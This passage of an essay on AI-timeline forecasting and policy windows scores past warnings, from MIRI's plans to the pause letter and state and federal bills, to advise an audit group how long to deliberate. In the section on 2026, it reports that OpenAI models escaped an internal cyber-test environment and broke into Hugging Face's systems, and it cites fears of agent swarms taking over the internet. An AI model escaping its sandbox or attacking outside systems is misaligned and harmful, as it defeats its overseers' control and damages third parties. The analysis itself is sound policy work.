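If r is one half, the political rate of 35 per cent a year counts as 17 per cent. Adding 17 per cent for AI gives 35 per cent, and the group in the table should investigate for ten months instead of six.

Kingdon's theory doesn't provide a value for r, but it does suggest that the group should do much of its deliberation while the political window is closed, when another month of reading can't make it miss a vote. The group will then have an answer ready when the next legislator calls, though the AI rate still applies while it deliberates.

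## Past warnings that time for safety research was running out

A donor to the audit group might dismiss the shorter forecasts by saying that people who worry about AI have claimed for twenty years that time is nearly up. If she is right, the group should assume a lower closing rate and study for longer. To check, the group has to find out what those people predicted, and by what date.

### Scoring a warning

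To score a warning, the group needs to know which opportunity its authors expected to close, by when, how likely they thought that was, and what happened. It should also record what they did differently because of the warning, since people act on a deadline long before anyone can tell whether it was right.

Suppose an alarmed view gave a window a 50 per cent chance of closing within three years, a sceptical view gave it 10 per cent, and the group thought the two views equally likely to be right. Three years pass and nothing closes. The alarmed view gave that result a 50 per cent chance and the sceptical view 90 per cent, so the probability of the alarmed view is now

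(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.36

One lapsed warning lowers the probability of the alarmed view only from 50 to 36 per cent, because even the people who held it thought there was an even chance that nothing would happen. If the same view fails the same test again, its probability falls to 24 per cent, then to 15 per cent after a third failure and 9 per cent after a fourth.

If the window had closed, the probability of the alarmed view would have risen to 83 per cent. In this example, one correct warning is stronger evidence than two lapsed ones and nearly as strong as three.

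However, a run has to consist of separate tests, and ten people who repeat one forecast in the same year provide only one. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before. Their statements count as lapsed warnings only if they named a date that has passed.

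### What people claimed in 2017

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a well-known warning that gives no date, Yudkowsky (2017) argued against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close before starting work on its safety. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. In a later version, students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that would let people respond without fear of embarrassment.

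He wrote that neither he nor anyone else could predict when AGI would arrive, so he can't be proved wrong about that just because years have passed. He also expected experts to keep disagreeing until the very end, and so far they do, as the forecasts in the last section show. His prediction that nobody would be able to call AGI imminent without worrying about looking foolish has held up less well. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's warning will also be hard to check because it includes no date or number.

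MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its researchers put a "moderately higher" probability on AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They cited the growing money and talent in the field, and AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any major new idea. Their combined estimate still left a medium-to-high chance that AGI would not exist by 2035, so its absence in 2026 is hardly evidence against that estimate.

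An older forecast did fail. Around 2001, when MIRI still wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, Yudkowsky guessed that MIRI's own system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This was a hope rather than a warning, but it is still part of his forecasting record. If his range meant a 90 per cent chance by 2020 and a sceptic gave 10 per cent, someone who had trusted both views equally should put only 10 per cent on Yudkowsky's after this failure. The drop would be much smaller if he had given a 50 per cent chance.

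### MIRI's research push

MIRI changed its plans as soon as its timelines shortened. It gave more priority to its relations with OpenAI and DeepMind, because fewer new players would have time to enter the field before AGI. Nate Soares, its executive director, handed over administrative work to spend more time on research. MIRI also began a new line of research, which it kept private to avoid helping others build AGI sooner. At the end of the year, MIRI (2017) told donors it wanted about ten new research staff within two years. A year later, it had added two. Its spending still grew from $1.73 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020.

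MIRI's choice of research fits poorly with the shorter timelines. MIRI had written that an early AGI would probably share features with the machine learning systems of the day. Yet the project its leaders cared about most was a search for a different foundation for AI that would not depend on the usual way of training such systems. They chose it because they expected that most other designs could not be made safe afterwards without years of delay. But the plan would have taken a very long time, because researchers would have had to invent the new foundation and the leading companies would then have had to adopt it.

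MIRI had some record of how fast its research progressed. Each year, Soares forecast its progress in five public research areas on a scale from one to five, and later graded the results. Of his ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016, five were exactly right, three were too high and two were too low. All three overestimates were in the two areas that covered most of MIRI's work on machine learning. The new research was private, so outsiders had no such record for judging it.

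In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the researchers, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He gave up partly because the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue it, but that would take time away from finding a better plan.

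If AGI turns out to be further away than Soares thought, he did not necessarily stop too early. Doubts about the research itself could justify stopping even for someone with much longer timelines. Suppose the project needed 15 more years, and the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it had not already arrived, was constant. The project would have had a 31 per cent chance of finishing in time if the median time until AGI was nine years, and a 56 per cent chance if it was 18. Doubling the median would therefore make the project about 80 per cent more valuable, but lowering the estimated chance that it would ever work from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce its value by nine-tenths.

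### MIRI's move to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now prioritize public communication and policy over research. Stewart, who runs its newsletter, explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people want) in time, and had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. Some of its staff had been surprised by how impressive GPT-4 was and by how seriously officials took the risk of extinction. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan was even less likely to.

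In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how soon they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person answering 52. If the chance of AGI is the same each year, a nine-year median implies a 79 per cent chance of no AGI in the first three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's rate of 2 per cent a year implies 94 per cent. Three years have now passed without AGI, so someone who gave the two views equal weight at the time of the poll would lower the weight on MIRI's view only to 46 per cent.

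A later statement is even harder to test. In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away, so nothing that happens in between would count much against the forecast.

MIRI's critics mostly attacked its other premise, that alignment researchers could not finish in time. One commenter on LessWrong thought they might do it within ten years. By the commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Conceptual advances can also look like no progress until they arrive, as Einstein's did. If progress comes in jumps, we can't predict much about the next year from a few slow ones. But the argument doesn't include how often such jumps occur, so it is a better reason to keep some people working on the problem than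 to accept the ten-year estimate.

Another critic had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. MIRI seemed overconfident then that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and now it seemed overconfident that alignment was out of reach. This critic still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50 per cent, which was more than enough to support a pause. The case for a pause therefore doesn't require MIRI's level of pessimism about research.

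Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, also dissented. She thought research was still MIRI's main advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, but over the next one to three years she expected more from persuading company decision-makers than from regulation.

In a comment on a newsletter from MIRI (2024), a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would cut the research the pause was meant to make time for. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some. The objection has merit because a successful pause would give researchers more time, making slow research more valuable. Somebody has to keep the field going until then, although it needn't be MIRI.

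One objection was that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose its credibility and could no longer warn people about anything else. Two people answered that MIRI should say what it believes and that others should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. One of them added that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought someone might solve alignment in time.

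By the end of 2025, according to MIRI (2025), the new strategy had produced a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, a draft international agreement and a communications team of about seven. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact, though one employee called the book a "slam dunk". The same employee thought a research push around 2020 had been the right bet even though it led to essentially nothing. It is fair to judge a bet by its odds rather than its result, but that requires odds recorded beforehand, and the employee gave none.

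### The charge that urgency pays

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, supposedly because revealing them might help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor argued that people gain money and influence by predicting AGI soon, and that listeners should therefore discount what they say.

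One reply is that urgent cases deserve attention first. Someone who thinks AGI might come in five years or in forty has good reason to prepare for the earlier date, because others will have time to prepare for the later one. A field of people who reason this way would talk mostly about short timelines without anyone exaggerating. This explains why they work on early arrival but doesn't justify calling it likely.

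MIRI's finances partly test whether it used deadlines mainly to raise money. Its 2017 appeal linked its planned growth to its new view of the strategic situation, and 358 donors helped it raise $2.5 million. That fits Taylor's account, but people who sincerely believed time was short would also have asked for money. MIRI's later decisions not to fundraise are better evidence. In 2020 it told supporters that its main project had failed, and it held no formal fundraiser. In the year it moved to policy, it dropped a planned fundraiser after finding that it had two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). Large grants had already made both decisions easier, but an organisation that used deadlines mainly to raise money would probably not have passed up either chance.

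People have sometimes risked their own money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. This is evidence that he believed his warnings, but not that they were correct.

Yudkowsky made a similar charge against people who think AGI is far off. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that it was, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that most confident talk of distant AGI was meant to please colleagues who disliked hype. If both he and Taylor are right, the audit group can't correct for bias by moving every forecast in one direction and has to check how the forecasts turned out.

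### Forecasts that proved too slow

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Fermi's forecast implies a 10 per cent chance of success, the same as the sceptical view in the scoring example. If someone had been equally confident in that view and a rival view that put the chance at 50 per cent, the chain reaction would have raised their confidence in the rival view from 50 to 83 per cent.

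Yudkowsky tells both stories because the forecasts in them failed. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, and he doesn't count how often either happened. Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts, described in the last section, is better evidence because it compares whole groups of forecasters. Todd found that most of them had predicted slower progress than occurred.

Sceptical forecasts can also depend on the wording of the question. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which 352 machine learning researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about every *occupation*, which is almost the same event, the figure was 121 years. At constant rates, these answers imply a 4.6 or a 1.7 per cent chance in the first three years. The difference hardly matters when weighing the sceptical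 forecast against an alarmed one that gives a 50 per cent chance over the same period. If someone began with equal confidence in the two forecasts and three years passed without the event, their confidence in the alarmed one would fall to 34 per cent with either sceptical figure.

Even people who give warnings can be too slow. Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks would get far, and later admitted he was wrong. A critic commenting on MIRI's 2025 appeal took this as a sign that he doesn't understand the systems he warns about. A MIRI employee replied that the argument for danger never depended on which method was used to build AI. That may be right, but MIRI's choice of research in 2017 did depend on the method, and it spent several years looking for an alternative to neural networks, which went on to produce GPT-4.

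### The deadlines that fall in 2027

Apart from Yudkowsky's early guess, none of the dates so far has passed. Several others will in 2027.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The team ended too early to show whether its July 2027 deadline was realistic, but its history shows that a company may announce a deadline and still give the work low priority.

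Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on that team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", then started an investment fund built around his forecast. The fund is a real commitment, but it can profit from the growth of AI companies even if AGI comes much later. "Strikingly plausible" is also too vague to score, since something plausible may well not happen.

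*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, is much easier to check because it describes month by month how AI might automate coding by March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors presented this as a plausible path, and some of them expected a later date. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for the first year. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, coding would be automated about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

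At that point the warning seemed to be going out of date and Kokotajlo had lengthened his timelines, but he shortened them again over the year, as the last section described. He and his colleagues publish each revision, so anyone can see that their timelines have moved in both directions.

The audit group should not treat these as three independent tests, because Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the Superalignment team all worked at OpenAI and had access to much of the same evidence. But the group could still learn a good deal from a single test. The AI Futures Project's range for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 centres on 50 per cent, while a rate of 2 per cent a year implies about 2 per cent for 2027. If the group now considers these two views equally likely and no such AI arrives by the end of 2027, it should then give the shorter timeline a probability of 34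 per cent. If such AI does arrive, that probability should be 96 per cent, but by then it may be too late for an audit law.

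## Past warnings that the political window was closing

Suppose the legislator tells the audit group that this session is the last chance to pass an audit law. Politicians and advocates have made similar claims about AI since early 2023. The group can score these claims as it scored the research warnings, and the exact dates of votes and signatures make this easier. But a failed bill can return a year later in a weaker form, so some windows partly reopen after they close.

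### The pause letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it.

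The letter called for a six-month pause but gave no date after which a pause would come too late. The Future of Life Institute still treated 22 September 2023 as the day the letter expired. In its newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the institute conceded that no pause had happened and that competition between the companies had intensified, and it called the moment a "critical, shrinking window of opportunity". In the institute's press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that no new laws had passed, while Bengio was pleased that governments had been so open to dialogue.

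That pause can no longer happen, because companies have since trained much stronger systems than GPT-4. People disagree about how much was lost by not pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

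Amodei's own company would have had to pause, so he is not a neutral judge. His objection addresses only part of the letter, which also asked policymakers for new regulators, liability for harm, and a system of auditing and certification. Training auditors can begin without a deceptive model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that more than three and a half years later, the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

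### The "narrow window" of 2023

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. In the speech, published as *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she spoke of "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly" and asked for the EU's AI Act to be adopted as soon as possible. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. But she didn't say when the window would close or how anyone would know, so later events could not prove her wrong.

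Seven weeks later, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the participants identified "a narrow window for clear, decisive, and committed action", because considerably more powerful models would come out the following year. But Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, and the Institute for Government quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

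The countries and companies did agree that governments would test new models before release, and they commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, called this limited but meaningful progress. The participants left the more ambitious ideas for later summits in South Korea and France. These included turning the companies' voluntary promises into law, making developers prove that a model was safe before deployment, and letting governments test models early in training.

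### A veto in California

California's SB 1047 had a real deadline, because Governor Gavin Newsom had to sign or veto the bill by the end of September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

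Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they warned that the opportunity to set up effective AI governance might not last indefinitely, another claim without a date. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a new bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the vetoed bill's audits and broader liability.

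The audit group can use this case to estimate r, the share of the value of its choice that it would recover if its window closed and later reopened. Suppose it thinks SB 53 achieved 40 per cent of what SB 1047 would have, after allowing for the lost year. If every failed bill came back like this, r would be 0.4. In the earlier example with a two-year median for the political window and a four-year median for AI, the group should then investigate for nine months instead of six. If a failed bill has only an even chance of coming back, r is 0.2 and the answer is about seven months. One Californian bill can't establish either figure, and Wiener was still in office to try again. The group should ask its own legislator whether she would still be in office to reintroduce a failed bill.

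### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. One Republican who voted for the bill said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause. In a newspaper essay that June, Amodei objected that a ten-year ban was far too blunt because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

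The states kept their powers, but new attempts to limit them soon followed. Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar clause into the annual defence bill that autumn. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The following June, two members of Congress published a draft that would have displaced state rules for three years. It grew into the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The act would probably have blocked a state audit law like the group's.

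But on 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. By early December, as Hashim and colleagues point out, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, none of which would override stricter state laws.

The warnings about federal preemption may have been justified even though three attempts in Congress failed. If each attempt had a one in five chance of success, there was only about an even chance that all three would fail. The group's estimate of its closing rate left out this danger and should include it, though at a lower rate than the group would have used in the summer of 2025.

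### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress.

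The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development and left open whether anyone should use it yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says this distinction let people sign even if they thought it too early to slow down. One signatory from Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. This is another example of the option value of waiting, since the ability to slow down can be worth having even for someone who doubts he would ever want to use it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said development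 might have to slow down.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face attack could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safer. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

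He gives a rough date range for his worry, March to September 2027, which makes it more useful than most of the earlier claims. But he is describing what a swarm *could* do, so an undamaged internet in October 2027 would not settle whether he was right.

Governments responded within weeks. In late September, the White House and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and an ongoing dialogue (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but compliance is voluntary (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed both agreements and set out principles for binding legislation.

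One of Dario Amodei's proposals would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but for now Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's original plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, and now thinks 85 would be more accurate than 50.

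Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous stage. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which at least reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Even these totals assume that a company would otherwise have put each model to work the day it finished training.

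### How the claims turned out

The table includes one more claim, from November 2026. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill on emergency shutdowns of AI systems before its term ends in early January.

| Claim or deadline | Date | What was to close | What followed by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and its "shrinking window" | March and September 2023 | The chance to pause before anyone trained systems stronger than GPT-4 | No pause, and companies trained stronger systems | Closed |
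| Von der Leyen's "narrowing window" | September 2023 | The chance to guide AI responsibly | The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 | Too vague to score |
| Bletchley's "narrow window" | November 2023 | The chance for decisive global action | Testing agreements and a scientific report, but no binding rules | Too vague to score |
| Newsom's deadline on SB 1047 | September 2024 | The chance to pass that bill | A veto, then the weaker SB 53 a year later | Closed and reopened |
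| Ten-year block on state AI laws | May to July 2025 | States' power to regulate AI | The Senate removed the clause, 99 to 1 | Stayed open |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | The chance to build a brake before AI research speeds up | A pacing clause in a draft federal bill | Too vague to score |
| Amodei's six to twelve months | September 2026 | Time to add safeguards before AI agents could take over the internet | Voluntary measures and proposals for laws | Not yet due |
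| Lieu's call to act before the new Congress | November 2026 | The chance to pass his bill in this term | The bill was still in committee | Not yet due |

Only three of the eight claims can be scored so far, and each had a different result. This record gives little support to a donor who wants to dismiss every claim of a last chance, or to a legislator who is making one. The three scorable claims each concerned a specific action, such as training a stronger model or passing a particular clause. The vague ones concerned the chance to guide or control AI in general, which could shrink for years without anyone being able to say that it had gone.

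If Lieu misses his deadline, his bill will lapse, but he can reintroduce it in January, when he joins the leadership of a House that his party controls. The legislator in the audit group's state may be in a similar position, and by "this session" she could mean only that she would rather not start over.

### What reopened the window

Kingdon's account of policy windows fits 2026 well. The July breach was the pressing problem, and the November elections brought political change. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many may have been thinking about electricity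 bills, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

People who already had proposals moved fastest. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced their shutdown bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft its sponsors had published in June, before the breach became public. METR, which was already evaluating AI models, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices and published its findings in November. Anthropic could hardly have acted on its promise so soon if METR had still been recruiting its first evaluators.

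Some older ideas also came back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended licences that developers could get only by proving that their systems were safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced around the start of December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The employees' letter asked for the means to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and about four months later the draft SAFE AI Act proposed giving a government agency that power. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar revived the idea of pausing AI development until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. Neither has passed, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

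The resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier proposals influenced these bills, because congressional staff could have reached the same ideas on their own. Groups that had a proposal ready and got no answer are also harder to find. Still, some preparation must have come first, because nobody could have negotiated a detailed bill from nothing in the two days that Lieu and his colleague took.

By early December, none of the three leading federal bills had become law. The quickest changes came from companies and the White House, which didn't need a majority in Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though it would allow emergency orders almost at once. With a four-year median for transformative AI, that delay leaves the later measures with 77 per cent of their value. At the AI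 Futures Project's rates, it leaves between 25 and 57 per cent.

### A hasty law and a missed chance

Colorado shows what can go wrong when legislators hurry. In April 2024, senators introduced a bill to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. The legislature passed it four weeks later, on the last day of the session. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said publicly that he had reservations, and he asked legislators to fix it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed it until the end of June 2026.

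The damage spread beyond Colorado. Polis himself supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump's executive order of December 2025 used Colorado's law as an example of harmful state regulation. Opponents could use a law that its own supporters had to keep repairing as an argument against better ones elsewhere. If the audit group helps rush through a badly drafted bill, the harm may reach other states too. Part of the opposition was to the law's purpose, though, and better drafting would not have removed it.

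Lieu's bill has a similar weakness, although Congress can still correct it. It covers systems that companies offer to other people, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast notes. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill as written may not cover the event that drew attention to it. A bill finished before the breach could easily have such a gap, so sponsors who use a sudden political opening should check their text against the event that created it.

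The Bletchley summit is the clearest case in which delay lost a chance. Participants put off legally binding commitments in November 2023, when the US government had just issued an executive order on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made another set of voluntary promises. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the proposals deferred from Bletchley to Paris had lost their most important potential supporter, the US government. Trump had taken office and revoked the order, and his vice-president told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final declaration.

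A harder push in 2023 might still have failed, because binding rules were never on the agenda and China, the United States and the EU would all have had to agree. But the participants were right that time was short, even if they were wrong to give the next generation of models as the reason. An American election on a known date did more to close the window. A group that is told its window is narrow should check the political calendar before AI forecasts.

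### Why the record misleads

Warnings that people act on can look false afterwards. Suppose an attempt to override state AI laws succeeds 60 per cent of the time when nobody resists, and 20 per cent of the time when advocates campaign against it. If advocates campaigned every time, four in five attempts would fail. If they then took that record as a reason to stop campaigning, the success rate would rise to 60 per cent. The 99 to 1 vote in the Senate followed weeks of lobbying by state officials and others, so it isn't evidence of how great the danger would have been without that lobbying.

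The cases in the table are also famous rather than randomly sampled. Thousands of state bills die in committee every year and get little later coverage. If the windows for those bills close for good more often than California's did, the table makes reopening look too likely. The bias can also run the other way, because people remember a dramatic last chance that failed and forget a routine bill that passed on the second attempt.

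Several of the results also depend on one event, the Hugging Face breach. Without it, the employees' letter might have attracted less support, Amodei would have lacked one of his two main reasons for a slowdown, and Congress might still be debating how to override state laws. The audit group should count these results as one reopened window, and it can't plan on another breach in time for its own bill.

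## Choosing which arrival dates to plan for

The audit group can look up the date of the next election, but nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Of the group's possible projects, a pilot audit takes a few months, a law takes about two years to produce its first audits, and a programme to train auditors takes longer still. To choose between them, the group has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for.

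### Why the likeliest date is a poor guide

A natural approach is to choose the best project for the most likely arrival date. Suppose the group uses Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which gave transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35 per cent in the next and 37 per cent later. The hypothetical scores below show how much good three projects would do if AI arrived in each period. The last column gives each project's average score, weighted by the probability of each period.

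| Project | Current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | Later (37%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot audits | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Audit law | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Training auditors | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4.8 |

The law is the best project for the next term, which is the most likely single term, but it is the worst of the three on average. Ord's *Broad Timelines* discusses the same forecast and warns that people who act as if the most likely term were certain can't hedge against early arrival or use the extra time if AI arrives late. The most likely year is an even weaker guide. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. David Manheim, commenting on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), complained that people seem to treat their most likely outcome as practically certain.

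The scores in the table are estimates of leverage, so the group should divide its effort according to probability multiplied by leverage. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to leverage.

### An argument for extra weight on early dates

If AI arrives early, only the people already working on its safety will have had a chance to prepare. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this by comparing work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years ("soon") with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that ("later").

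An extra unit of work on either scenario is worth the probability of that scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work therefore achieves a tenth as much on a problem that will get ten times as much work in total. The value of work on the soon scenario, relative to work on the later one, is

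(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

where S stands for soon and L for later, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is all the work it will get before AI arrives.

Between five and eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each of three ratios. Their median estimate was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. They also estimated that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people see nearby problems more clearly, and that later arrival would get ten times as much work. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about 3.3 times as much as one on later arrival.

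That doesn't mean everybody should have switched. Under the same assumptions, the field achieves most when total work is proportional to probability times relevance. Early arrival should then get 0.33 times as much work as later arrival (0.22 × 1.5), but the researchers expected it to get only 0.1 times as much.

The model leaves out one of the main effects of early work, attracting more people. Cotton-Barratt's other model counts only this effect. If the work on each scenario grows exponentially, a group that adds 1 per cent to the work done so far keeps the total 1 per cent higher from then on, whenever AI arrives. The median estimate was that the later scenario had already received three times as much work, so adding 1 per cent to it took three times the effort. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite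 directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The researchers disagreed so much that the medians can mislead:

| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |
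| **Value of direct work, soon to later** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| **Value of growth, soon to later** | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

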